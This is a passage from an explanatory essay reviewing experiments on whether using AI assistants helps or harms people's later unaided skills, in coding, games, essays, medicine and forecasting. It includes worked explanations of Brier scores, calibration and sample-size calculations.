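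Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a summary by the company where Tamkin works, gives average quiz scores of 50 per cent for the AI group and 67 per cent for the group without AI. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which chance could easily explain. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and fixed them themselves, which may be why they did better.

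The quiz covered ideas the programmers had used a few minutes earlier and didn't require them to write any code. It therefore measured how well they understood their work, which probably helps in finding new solutions but isn't the same as being able to find them.

In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25 per cent still did. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings for AI use.

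### A board game and logic puzzles

In some tasks the help leaves hardly any trace. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, used Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over each other's. They gave 111 players an assistant that knew the best next move, and compared them with 100 players who had none. Players with the assistant finished the first endgame with 27.3 discs on average, against 21.5 for the others. (Both groups usually lost, since a win takes 33.)

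Everyone then played two similar endgames alone. The players who had used AI averaged 0.25 discs more than the others, with a confidence interval from −0.6 to +1.1. Their earlier advantage of nearly six discs had almost vanished, but they hadn't become noticeably worse, since the interval excludes an average loss of more than 0.6 discs. They still rated their own success in the unaided games higher than the other group rated theirs. Li and colleagues ran a similar study of 139 people playing Connect Four, but it had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the assistant helped or hurt.

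*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 124 people who solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in order from a set of clues. The participants worked alone, then for 20 minutes under one of three randomly assigned conditions, then alone again. One condition offered no help. In the other two, participants could give up a fraction of a point to learn where one object belonged, and the fraction was larger in one condition than in the other.

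Wu and colleagues measured skill as the number of objects placed correctly per minute. Between the first and last phases, people without AI improved by 1.95 objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66 and those with cheap help by 1.32. This is the expected order if help displaces learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference between cheap help and no AI had a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10, even in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction and is easier to pass. In the last phase, all three groups were about equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those without AI.

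Performance with help was a poor guide to later performance alone. Predictions of each person's final speed based on the middle phase were too high by 0.22 objects per minute for people who had asked for help and too low by 0.15 for the rest. An employer who judged trainees by their assisted work would make the same kind of mistake. But the people who asked for help had chosen to do so, so the result doesn't show that asking made them slower later.

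### When people learn more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite of the result in Turkey. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly allowed some students to use any AI tool and barred the rest from using AI, while proctors watched. All the students then took a short test without AI or notes.

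Students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the control group, which averaged 56 per cent. About a week later, 97 per cent of the students came back for a longer test with different questions, and the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead. When students wrote new essays without AI, the AI group also did better on style and on keeping to the question. Only about two thirds of the students who were allowed to use AI did so. Contractor and Reyes estimate that the immediate gain was about 10 points for students who used AI because they were allowed to.

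This experiment has the delay that most of the others lack, so it comes closest to measuring an Epistemic Transfer Effect. But the first test had only five questions, and students in the AI group broke its rules more often, although the researchers calculate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain. Also, much of what the students learned was information about a subject, whereas the students in Turkey had to solve new problems.

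Contractor and Reyes compare their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. The average effect of AI on learning is 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 57th percentile. Some effects are negative, including that of GPT Base (−0.19). Students who practised in class with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance gained 0.21 to 0.26, and those who used an AI tutor based on the course textbook gained 0.34.

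The average combines trials that compared AI with ordinary study and trials that compared it with another kind of good teaching. One of the successful trials took place in after-school English classes in Nigeria, where the extra teaching may have helped even without a chatbot.

AI can also write the teaching material in advance. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people studied mathematics with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. Those with ChatGPT's hints gained 17 per cent, and those without help gained 1.85 per cent. The human tutors' hints produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The lack of a significant difference doesn't by itself show that the two kinds of hints are equivalent.

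Even experts can learn from an AI. Schut and colleagues (2025) searched the inner workings of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, for ideas that are rare in human games. Four grandmasters chose moves in positions based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves in the same positions, and then tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than they had at the start. There was no control group, so practice may account for some of the improvement. However, a few more puzzles would not normally improve a grandmaster's play much, and the researchers had picked ideas that the players were unlikely to know.

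The kind of explanation an AI gives also matters. Trattner describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in which people recommended exercises with advice from an AI. One group read ordinary explanations, which gave reasons for the AI's choice, and another read contrastive explanations, which gave reasons for preferring that choice to the one a person would probably have made. The second group did better alone immediately afterwards. Both groups had AI help, so this doesn't show that either did better than people who practised without it.

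### Which part of the work the assistant takes over

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for relying on something outside one's head, such as a calculator or shopping list, to save mental effort. Offloading doesn't necessarily prevent learning. If Nadia has an assistant type out the salaries and pensions in her two job offers, she loses only practice in typing, but if it also decides which differences matter, she loses practice in the skill she will need to compare future offers.

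This could explain why the results from Turkey and Middlebury differ. The Turkish students were supposed to learn by solving problems, and the chatbot could solve the problems for them. At Middlebury, the knowledge test covered what the students had read, and AI mostly reduced their writing work. Students who could use it spent 12 per cent less time on writing and 10 per cent more on reading and searching for information. They also enjoyed the work more. Contractor and Reyes randomised access to AI but not how students spent their time, so the extra reading is only a plausible cause of the gain.

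Bastani and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that GPT Base taught students mistakes. They asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, and it was right only 51 per cent of the time. They reasoned that if wrong answers caused the harm, students should have done especially badly on exam problems similar to those GPT Base got wrong. Practice marks did fall steeply on problems the chatbot often got wrong, which suggests that students copied from it. But the chatbot's reasoning errors made little further difference to exam marks, though the results for its arithmetic errors are less clear. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the harm came mainly from students using the chatbot as a "crutch".

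Their analysis makes the first explanation less likely but doesn't prove the second. For problems that GPT Base always solved correctly, the estimated loss in the exam was 3.5 marks, with a standard error of 2.7, so it could be due to chance. The experiments by Liu and colleagues support the second explanation better, because people did worse after using an assistant that had the correct solutions.

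*Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026) describes a study in which 216 members of chess clubs trained at home on an online platform for 12 weeks. Everyone received the same automatic tips at certain moments in a game. According to the project's *Research platform overview*, players in one of the two conditions could also ask for help that revealed the solution.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that players who could ask for help improved by 30 per cent, while those who got only the automatic tips improved by 64 per cent. Both groups had AI, so the study can't show whether the tips were better than ordinary training. But the option to ask was the only planned difference between the two versions, so it is the most likely reason for the gap. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the magazine of the business school where Poulidis studies,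 the players knew they were relying on the AI too much, yet went on to use it more. Warning people about overreliance may therefore not be enough to prevent it.

### Giving up sooner

People who have just used an assistant may also stop trying. Liu and colleagues measured persistence by counting skipped problems, because wrong answers carried no penalty and a participant could always guess. The AI group skipped more problems in the first experiment, but the exclusion rule distorted that comparison. In the reading experiment, the AI group skipped 8 per cent of the questions and the control group 1 per cent. In the second fractions experiment, the AI group skipped 10 per cent and the control group 7 per cent, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.24).

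Skipping accounts for only part of the lower scores. In the second experiment, the AI group solved about 79 per cent of the problems they attempted, compared with about 83 per cent for the control group. Some people in the AI group who kept going also made more mistakes, or perhaps tried less hard.

Liu and colleagues offer two possible reasons. People who get answers in seconds may come to expect that speed and find ordinary work slow and tiring. Or they may never find out what they can do without help, and so give up on problems they could have solved. The experiments tested neither explanation, and they do not rule out a third, that participants were annoyed. The AI group lost a tool that had been doing the work, without warning, and had no financial reason to continue, while the control group lost a sidebar of solutions it had already seen.

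To distinguish annoyance from a lasting change, researchers could pay for correct answers and give the test a day later. Some results already suggest that people can do worse without giving up. The exam in Turkey counted towards students' grades, so they had a reason to keep trying. In the logic puzzle study, participants were paid for each correct solution, and those who had received cheap help took longer than the others but were just as accurate.

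### Asking for answers or for explanations

Within the AI groups, people who used the assistant to understand the task usually did better afterwards than people who used it to get the task done. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings of their programmers and sorted them into six patterns:

| How the programmer used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
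| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35 |
| Had it repeatedly find or check for errors | 4 | 31 | 24 |

The programmers who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those who had no AI, and took only two and a half minutes longer than those who had the assistant do everything. But the groups were very small, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more capable from the start.

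The same problem affects the larger groups in the second fractions experiment. Of the participants with AI, 61 per cent said they mainly used it to get answers, and this group later solved 65 per cent of the problems alone. Another 27 per cent asked for hints or clarification and later solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group's 77 per cent. The three groups of users did about equally well on the easy fractions at the start, so Liu and colleagues believe they began with similar skill.

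The remaining 12 per cent said they hadn't used the assistant at all. They solved 89 per cent of the problems, 12 points more than the control group, who had also practised without AI. The AI is therefore very unlikely to have caused the difference. People who ignore an assistant when they are free to copy from it are probably better at fractions or keener to do them, and a test of three very easy problems was probably too crude to reveal this. In that case, the answer-seekers' low score is also partly due to their being less skilled or less keen.

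Li and colleagues did more to check for such differences. In Othello, players who more often told the assistant what they were thinking did better in the later games alone (a correlation of 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match). Players who more often asked for a move did worse in those games (−0.22), although they did better while the assistant was there. Before the assistant appeared, players rated their own skill and made a first move alone, and neither the ratings nor the quality of that move was related to how much they later thought aloud. This makes it less likely that players who were already better simply talked more, but people who enjoy working things out might both think aloud and learn faster.

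In the logic puzzles, Wu and colleagues found that the share of time people spent thinking before they asked for help predicted how much they improved, although the lower end of the interval for this effect was barely above zero. The number of requests for help did not predict improvement. At Middlebury, students who used AI to explain things kept their gains a week later, while those who had it write their essays lost the higher essay marks they had received with its help. In both studies, people chose how to use the AI.

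The evidence that explanations are better than answers is mostly correlational. The comparison of GPT Base with GPT Tutor doesn't have this weakness, because students didn't choose their chatbot, but GPT Tutor also differed in having the correct solutions and the teachers' advice. The chess study more cleanly isolates the effect of being able to ask for solutions, but it shows little about explanations, since players in both conditions got the same tips.

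Li and colleagues did establish one causal link, between how people ask for help and the help they get. They rewrote real messages from their players and sent them to the assistant again with everything else unchanged. The assistant more often just gave the next move when a message asked for it directly, and more often described the position on the board when a message asked whether the previous move had been a mistake. To find out whether how people ask also changes what they learn, researchers could give everyone the same assistant and instruct a randomly chosen half to ask only for explanations.

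### Longer use at work and at school

None of these experiments lasted more than a few months, and most took less than two hours. People who worry about a gradual loss of skill often point to a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that doctors carried out without AI before and after their centres introduced an AI system that helps to detect adenomas. Trattner reports that the detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4 per cent before the system arrived to 22.4 per cent afterwards.

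If the AI caused this, the loss is serious, because doctors working alone would be finding adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients. But the study only compared results before and after the AI was introduced, and other things may have changed in the meantime. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Once the AI was available, doctors may also have used it for the patients they were most worried about, leaving lower-risk patients for the examinations without it. Even if the AI was responsible, the figures can't show whether the doctors had lost some skill or had just grown used to looking less carefully.

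Trattner also cites a study by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), who followed 26,811 secondary school students in China over 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework marks rose and their closed-book exam marks fell. This is the same pattern as in Turkey, but over a much longer period. The students weren't assigned to AI at random, however, so the estimate is valid only if those who started using it would otherwise have progressed like those who hadn't yet started. That would not be true of students who turned to AI because they were falling behind.

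An experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024), also cited by Trattner, had more reassuring results. People made a series of decisions in a changing situation. AI helped them while they had it, and the researchers detected neither a loss of skill nor any learning afterwards.

Hospitals could get much better evidence, at little extra cost, on how using AI affects doctors' ability to do colonoscopies without it. A group of hospitals that buys a detection system can rarely install it everywhere at once. The group could choose at random which centres get the system first, have doctors at every centre do some examinations without AI, and compare the centres' detection rates in those examinations over the same months.

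## Predicting events after AI help

The students in Turkey and the programmers learning Trio answered questions whose answers the researchers already knew, but a forecasting test has no answer key when people take it. If Nadia gives the training company a 70 per cent chance of still holding its largest contract in a year, nobody can mark her forecast until the year is over, and the assistant can't give her the answer before then.

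This makes forecasts an attractive way to test whether an assistant improves people's understanding, especially in subjects where experts disagree. The argument has three premises:

1. People who understand a subject better make better forecasts about it.
2. Events decide who was right, so testers don't have to trust the assistant.
3. If people who had the assistant forecast better than a control group, the help is the reason.

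Even if all of this is true, the assistant may not have improved anyone's understanding, because people can also get a better forecast by copying the assistant's.

### What a forecast shows about the forecaster

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, gave people reasoning tests and had them forecast real events. Among the 35 who worked without AI, better reasoners made smaller errors (a correlation of about −0.45). Among the 42 who had an AI model, the correlation was only −0.08. Forecasts that people make with AI may therefore reflect their own abilities much less than forecasts they make alone.

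How well people forecast events is an imperfect measure of how well they understand a subject. Someone who knows everything about coins still can't predict a toss, and people who know little about a subject can forecast fairly well by assuming that nothing much will change. In a tournament in early 2026 on Metaculus, a website where people and AI systems forecast events, 67 per cent of the yes-or-no questions resolved as No. Metaculus instructs its own AI forecasters to put extra weight on the status quo. A person who picked up this one habit from an assistant would gain a real but narrow skill, and would probably score better on many subjects without learning anything about them.

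Skill at forecasting may not carry over to every field either. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it then solved one. One such miss proves little, since events given a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in twenty, but repeated misses in the same direction are harder to explain by chance.

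### The Brier score

Researchers usually score probability forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast for a question, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of questions. Lower scores are better. If Nadia says 70 per cent and the company keeps its contract, she scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on that question. If it loses the contract, she scores 0.49. Someone who answers 50 per cent to everything always scores 0.25.

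The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that people get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. Suppose the true probability is p and Nadia states q. With probability p the event happens and she scores (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it doesn't and she scores q². Her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty of the event, so her forecast cannot change it. The term (q − p)² comes from her own error and is zero only when q equals p. If the true chance is 70 per cent, her expected score is 0.21 if she says 70 per cent, 0.25 if she says 90 per cent and 0.30 if she says 100 per cent.

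Scoring people on the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, can reward exaggeration, even though it looks equally sensible. At a true chance of 70 per cent, Nadia's expected gap for a forecast of q would be 0.7 − 0.4q, so she would do best by saying 100 per cent. People who had learned to overstate their confidence would then score better.

The proof assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, which is often false when people predict their own lives (see "How a prediction about oneself can make itself true"). It also assumes that people care about their expected score. If only the winner of a contest gets a prize, participants may improve their chance of winning by gambling on extreme forecasts. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce this temptation by drawing the winners of three $100 prizes at random from the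 ten best forecasters.

### Calibration

Over many forecasts, testers can check whether events that a person gave 70 per cent happened about 70 per cent of the time. If they did, and the same holds for her other probabilities, she is well calibrated. Suppose Nadia has made 100 forecasts:

| Probability she stated | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 10% |
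| 30% | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 60% |

She is well calibrated except when she feels nearly sure. If she had said 60 per cent on those last ten questions, her Brier score would have fallen from 0.174 to 0.165. She may have been unlucky, but if all ten events had a 90 per cent chance and were unrelated, six or fewer of them would happen only about once in 80 tries.

A person can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Of Nadia's 100 events, 33 happened, so someone who answered 33 per cent every time would be perfectly calibrated. The Brier score penalises this failure to distinguish between events, so that person would get 0.221, considerably worse than Nadia despite her overconfidence. An assistant could improve people's calibration by teaching them to doubt themselves, or improve their ability to tell likely events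 from unlikely ones by teaching them about the subject. Testers who report only an overall score can't tell which of these improved.

### Questions that nobody can look up

The outcomes of events can replace a trusted grader only if they are still unknown when people make their forecasts. ForecastBench, a continuously updated test of AI forecasting, uses questions about events that haven't been decided. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that an AI therefore can't have learned the outcomes in training.

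Using questions that have already been resolved is quicker but riskier. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) used predictions that AI models made in 2025 about questions resolved between 2019 and 2025, and acknowledges that some answers might have been available to the models. An experiment on people would have the same problem. If an assistant's training data included the result of last year's election, its users could look like excellent forecasters, and users with a search engine could look up the result themselves.

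Sometimes the answer to a forecasting question already exists but is secret. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) had people and trading programs bet on whether 30 published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The results of the repeat studies were not yet public, so participants couldn't look them up. This design suits tests because researchers can release the results as soon as people have made their forecasts.

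People still have to write the questions and decide what counts as a Yes. Organisers of the Metaculus tournament cancelled 30 of its 327 questions, including one that was too ambiguous. If Nadia's company loses its largest contract and signs a new one with the same client a week later, the testers need a rule, written in advance, for whether that counts as a Yes.

### Copying the assistant's forecast

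A forecast is a single number, so it is easier to copy than the answers in most tests of problem-solving. Suppose Nadia's own forecasts average a Brier score of 0.20 and the assistant's average 0.12. If she submits the assistant's forecasts as her own, her score improves by 40 per cent even though she has learned nothing.

Two comparisons help separate copying from other effects. Testers can have the assistant forecast the same questions alone, to see whether people add anything to its forecasts. They can also later give people new questions without the assistant, to see what they learned. In the invented results below, the assistant alone scores 0.12, and a control group that never had it scores 0.20 in the later test.

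| What people do with the assistant | Before | With the assistant | Two weeks later, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat its forecasts | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Correct its forecasts using what they already know | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Repeat its forecasts but study its reasons | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

People who study the assistant's reasons can't be told apart from people who just copy its forecasts until the assistant is removed. People who correct the assistant are valuable when working with it, but they haven't become better forecasters. Tests of how well people check solutions need a similar comparison, the deference baseline (see "Testing whether people can tell right solutions from wrong ones").

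Even a score better than the assistant's own doesn't prove that people reasoned well with it, because simply averaging their forecasts with the assistant's can produce one. Suppose Nadia gives two events 90 and 50 per cent, the assistant gives them 50 and 90, and both events happen. Each gets a Brier score of 0.13. If Nadia had averaged the two forecasts, giving each event 70 per cent, she would have got a better score of 0.09. Averaging works when forecasters make different mistakes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can add more than a stronger one who repeats what they already say. Testers should therefore also calculate the score of a simple average of the person's first forecast and the assistant's.

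People can copy forecasts from sources other than the assistant. On prediction markets, people buy and sell bets on future events, and the price of a bet serves as a public estimate of the event's probability. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price for its market questions. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) found that 442 entrants had done worse on these questions than the price they were shown, and that none had demonstrably beaten it after he corrected for the number of entrants tested. Most would have scored better by copying the price. A later test without AI would therefore also have to restrict access to market prices and published AI forecasts, or people could copy those instead.

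### How good the copied forecasts are

Copying an AI's forecast is far more tempting than it was a year ago. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that AI models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August, de Neufville, who now works with an AI forecasting company, judged in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that they were close. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time.

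Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasters from its tournament. It combines each group's forecasts into one and hides the professionals' answers from the AIs. On a question that resolves Yes, the AI team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the professionals', so zero is a tie. The AI team averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, so it typically gave what happened a probability about 18 per cent lower than the professionals did. In spring 2026 it averaged −1.25.

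*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap shrank to −0.26 in the summer of 2026, far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). The best individual people were still ahead of the best individual AIs, and professionals took the top four places.

ForecastBench results support the same conclusion. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. But the superforecasters had last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute estimated how they would have done on newer questions. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that continuously improving AIs were compared with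 a "frozen human baseline". The institute acknowledges this weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The Metaculus comparison is better evidence on this point because its professionals forecast the same questions as the AIs in the same weeks.

Late in 2026, the best AI systems and the best people are about equally good at ordinary forecasting questions. Alexander estimates that general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems. An ordinary user who copies an assistant's forecasts can expect to do much better than she would alone, so her score with the assistant is weak evidence of her own skill.

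### An experiment with good and bad advisers

The largest experiment on people forecasting with an assistant used much older models. In November 2023 Schoenegger and colleagues recruited 1,152 people online, randomly assigned each to one of three chatbots, and analysed results from 991. One chatbot ran on GPT-4 Turbo and was told to follow the habits of superforecasters, such as looking first at how often similar things have happened. Another ran on the same model but was told to be overconfident and ignore these base rates. The control group got an older, weaker model that was told not to make forecasts.

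Everyone predicted six quantities for the end of December, including the dollar's value in roubles, the number of migrants arriving in Europe across the Mediterranean and the number of commercial flights in operation. Because the answers were quantities, the researchers scored each guess by its distance from the true value instead of using a Brier score. They adjusted these errors so they could average them across questions.

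Average error was 24 per cent lower with the good adviser than in the control group, and 28 per cent lower with the deliberately bad one. The difference between the two advisers could easily be due to chance. When the researchers asked the advisers for forecasts directly, the good adviser was closer to the truth on all six questions. For example, its forecast of the number of migrants was 20 per cent too high, while the bad adviser's was 471 per cent too high.

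One question, on Bitcoin's hash rate (a measure of the computing power on its network), had a large influence on the results. Some participants seem to have given the price of a bitcoin instead. Without this question, the good adviser reduced errors by 41 per cent and the bad one by 29 per cent, and the difference between them became statistically significant. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data, so this result needs replication.

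The researchers suggest that the bad adviser helped because discussing numbers and uncertainty made people think harder. Copying may also explain part of the gain, because a number that is 50 per cent wrong can still be better than the guess of someone who has no idea how many aircraft are flying. On the dollar's value in roubles, where the bad adviser was 70 per cent too high, its users did worse than the control group. But they did better than the control group on the number of AI papers published in a month, although the adviser's answer was 322 per cent too high. The experiment doesn't isolate the reason for the gain, as the survey of AI forecasting also notes.

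Random assignment makes it reasonable to credit the advisers with the gain, but the control group used a weaker chatbot that refused to give forecasts. Nobody worked without a chatbot, so the results don't show whether the advisers were better than no AI. The researchers also excluded people who failed an attention check or never used their chatbot, so this was not an intention-to-treat analysis.

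### Four ways of forecasting in a small pilot

Ming's pilot used newer models and real Brier scores. In the main study, 78 adults in Berkeley, California, worked in teams of three. Twelve teams had no AI and fourteen had one of four models. Each team saw 10 of 30 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. Each person entered their own forecasts. The questions resolved between November 2025 and January 2026.

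Ming then sorted the people who had AI by how they used it. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50 per cent would score 25.

| How people forecast | People | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 14.7 | 14.4 to 15.0 |
| Adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 | 9.7 to 11.0 |
| Used the model to confirm a guess | 9 | 31.7 | 20.6 to 42.7 |
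| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 | 3.5 to 4.1 |

The four models alone averaged 5.5, and the best two scored 4.6. The market price scored 3.5. People who adopted the model's answer did better than people without AI but worse than even the weakest model, which scored 7.1 by itself. They would have scored better if they had copied the model's answers more closely. The nine people who reasoned with the model beat every model and came close to the market price. Those who used it to confirm a guess did worse than if they had answered 50 per cent every time.

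These differences are large, but they don't show that reasoning with an AI makes people better forecasters, because nobody assigned people to these ways of working. The nine successful reasoners had also scored much higher than other AI users on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other people's perspectives, and somewhat higher on reasoning, so they might have done well with any tool. Ming therefore calls the comparisons descriptive and is preparing a larger study.

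The difference between everyone who had AI and everyone who didn't is smaller. The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, against 14.7 for the others. This 1.1-point gap could easily be chance, because scores varied so widely in the group that confirmed its guesses. Some groups' confidence intervals are also surprisingly narrow. When people answer only ten questions each, their averages should differ by several points through luck in the questions alone, but the 35 people without AI typically differed from their group's average by less than one point. Ming mentions this low variation as a limitation but doesn't explain it.

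A separate group of 30 people in the pilot used a model that asked questions and refused to give answers. Those whom Ming classed as people who would have copied scored 14.9, about the same as people without AI. This is a hint that the gain in the main study came from copying the model's numbers and not from anything people had learned. People rated their satisfaction with this model at only 1 or 2 out of 10.

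Neither Ming nor Schoenegger and colleagues later tested the same people on new questions without the assistant, so neither experiment can show a lasting gain. No well-known forecasting experiment seems to have included such a test.

### Training that lasted

Good evidence of lasting gains predates chatbots. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, competed in forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. It recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly gave some of them a short course in forecasting. The course taught them, among other things, to look for comparable past events, update their forecasts when news arrived and review their mistakes.

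In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock report that the course, which took less than an hour, improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent compared with volunteers who hadn't taken it. The trained volunteers did better in each of the four years. They made their forecasts over a season of many months, on questions that didn't exist when they took the course. Both groups could practise and read whatever they liked, so practice alone can't account for the difference between them.

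These gains are smaller than the 24 to 28 per cent in the chatbot experiment, but the two experiments measured error differently, and the volunteers had to forecast from what they remembered, without a trainer's help. An assistant meant to teach forecasting should be compared with such a course. Researchers could assign some people to a month with the assistant, some to the one-hour course and some to neither, and then give everyone new questions without AI.

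### How many questions a test needs

If people without training average a Brier score of 0.20, an improvement of 10 per cent is 0.02. Such a difference is hard to detect because luck has much larger effects. Suppose one person gives an event an 80 per cent chance and another gives it 70. The first person's score will be better by 0.05 if the event happens and worse by 0.15 if it doesn't.

To estimate how many questions they need, researchers can compare two forecasts on each question and take the difference in Brier scores. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, the required number is

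n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.2 / 0.02)² = 28² = 784

The 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 comes from 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Researchers would need 196 questions to detect a difference of 0.04 and 3,136 to detect one of 0.01.

Nadia would take about a year and a half to answer 784 questions at ten a week, but a trial can divide them among many people. If 800 people in two equal groups answer 20 questions each, about ten people in each group will answer any given question. Averaging those ten scores also makes the comparison on each question less noisy, so the trial might need fewer questions.

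Thousands of people answering the same six questions can't replace hundreds of questions, because a single unusual outcome can still decide the result, as the outcome of the Bitcoin question did in the experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues. Related questions cause a milder version of the problem. Ten questions about oil prices during one war may all depend on whether the war ends, so Metaculus gives some related questions less weight.

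Testers can reduce the effect of luck in a single outcome by comparing people's forecasts with those of a good crowd. If the crowd's probability is close to the true p, the squared difference between it and a person's forecast q approximates the (q − p)² part of the Brier score. Results are also available at once. But people then get credit for agreeing with the crowd even when it is wrong, and the test loses the main advantage of scoring forecasts against actual events.

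### Choosing questions and waiting for answers

Many questions are poor tests of skill. Schoenegger and colleagues asked whether an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more would occur anywhere in the world before the end of 2023, about six weeks away. Such earthquakes are so common that nearly everyone should say almost 100 per cent. By contrast, hardly anyone can predict whether a share price will rise or fall tomorrow. The most useful questions are those that well-informed people answer better than others.

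The kind of question also affects what a good score means. ForecastBench generates some questions automatically from databases of prices, conflicts and economic statistics, and takes others from prediction markets. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the market questions may be a better test of human-like skill, because they often concern unusual events, whereas AI is especially suited to looking up data and base rates. An assistant that teaches people to look up base rates might help them only with the database questions, so testers should report scores for the two types separately.

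Waiting for results is a serious practical problem. ForecastBench doesn't rank an AI system on its main table until 50 days after the system's first forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of the questions have resolved by then, mostly short-term ones. Researchers testing for lasting gains have to wait through a delay after practice and then wait for the events. With a delay of two weeks and questions that resolve within a month, they would have results about six weeks after the practice ended. They would know whether people had become better at predicting the next month, but Nadia needs to know what her working life will be like in several years.

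She also needs to predict what will happen *if* she takes each job. Alexander reports that AI models did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters. These questions are also hard to score, since Nadia can take only one of the jobs.

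The institute is working on a way around this for AI, using Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and replay from the same point to see what follows from each choice. The same method could work for people. Half the participants could practise with an assistant, and later everyone could predict, without AI, how a saved game would turn out after each of two decisions. The researchers could run the game many times that afternoon and score every forecast. They would still have to find out whether people who got better at predicting the game also got better at predicting anything else.

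## Predicting one's own and other people's wellbeing

Nadia could be right about the company's largest contract and still choose the wrong job, because she also has to predict how she will feel working there. This kind of prediction is called an affective forecast. It can be about her mood tomorrow, her satisfaction with a job in a year, or someone else's feelings, such as how a friend will cope with a divorce.

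In *Affective Forecasting*, a summary of their own and others' research, Wilson and Gilbert (2005) write that people generally know whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant. They are worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last.

### Close to the mark, or in the right order

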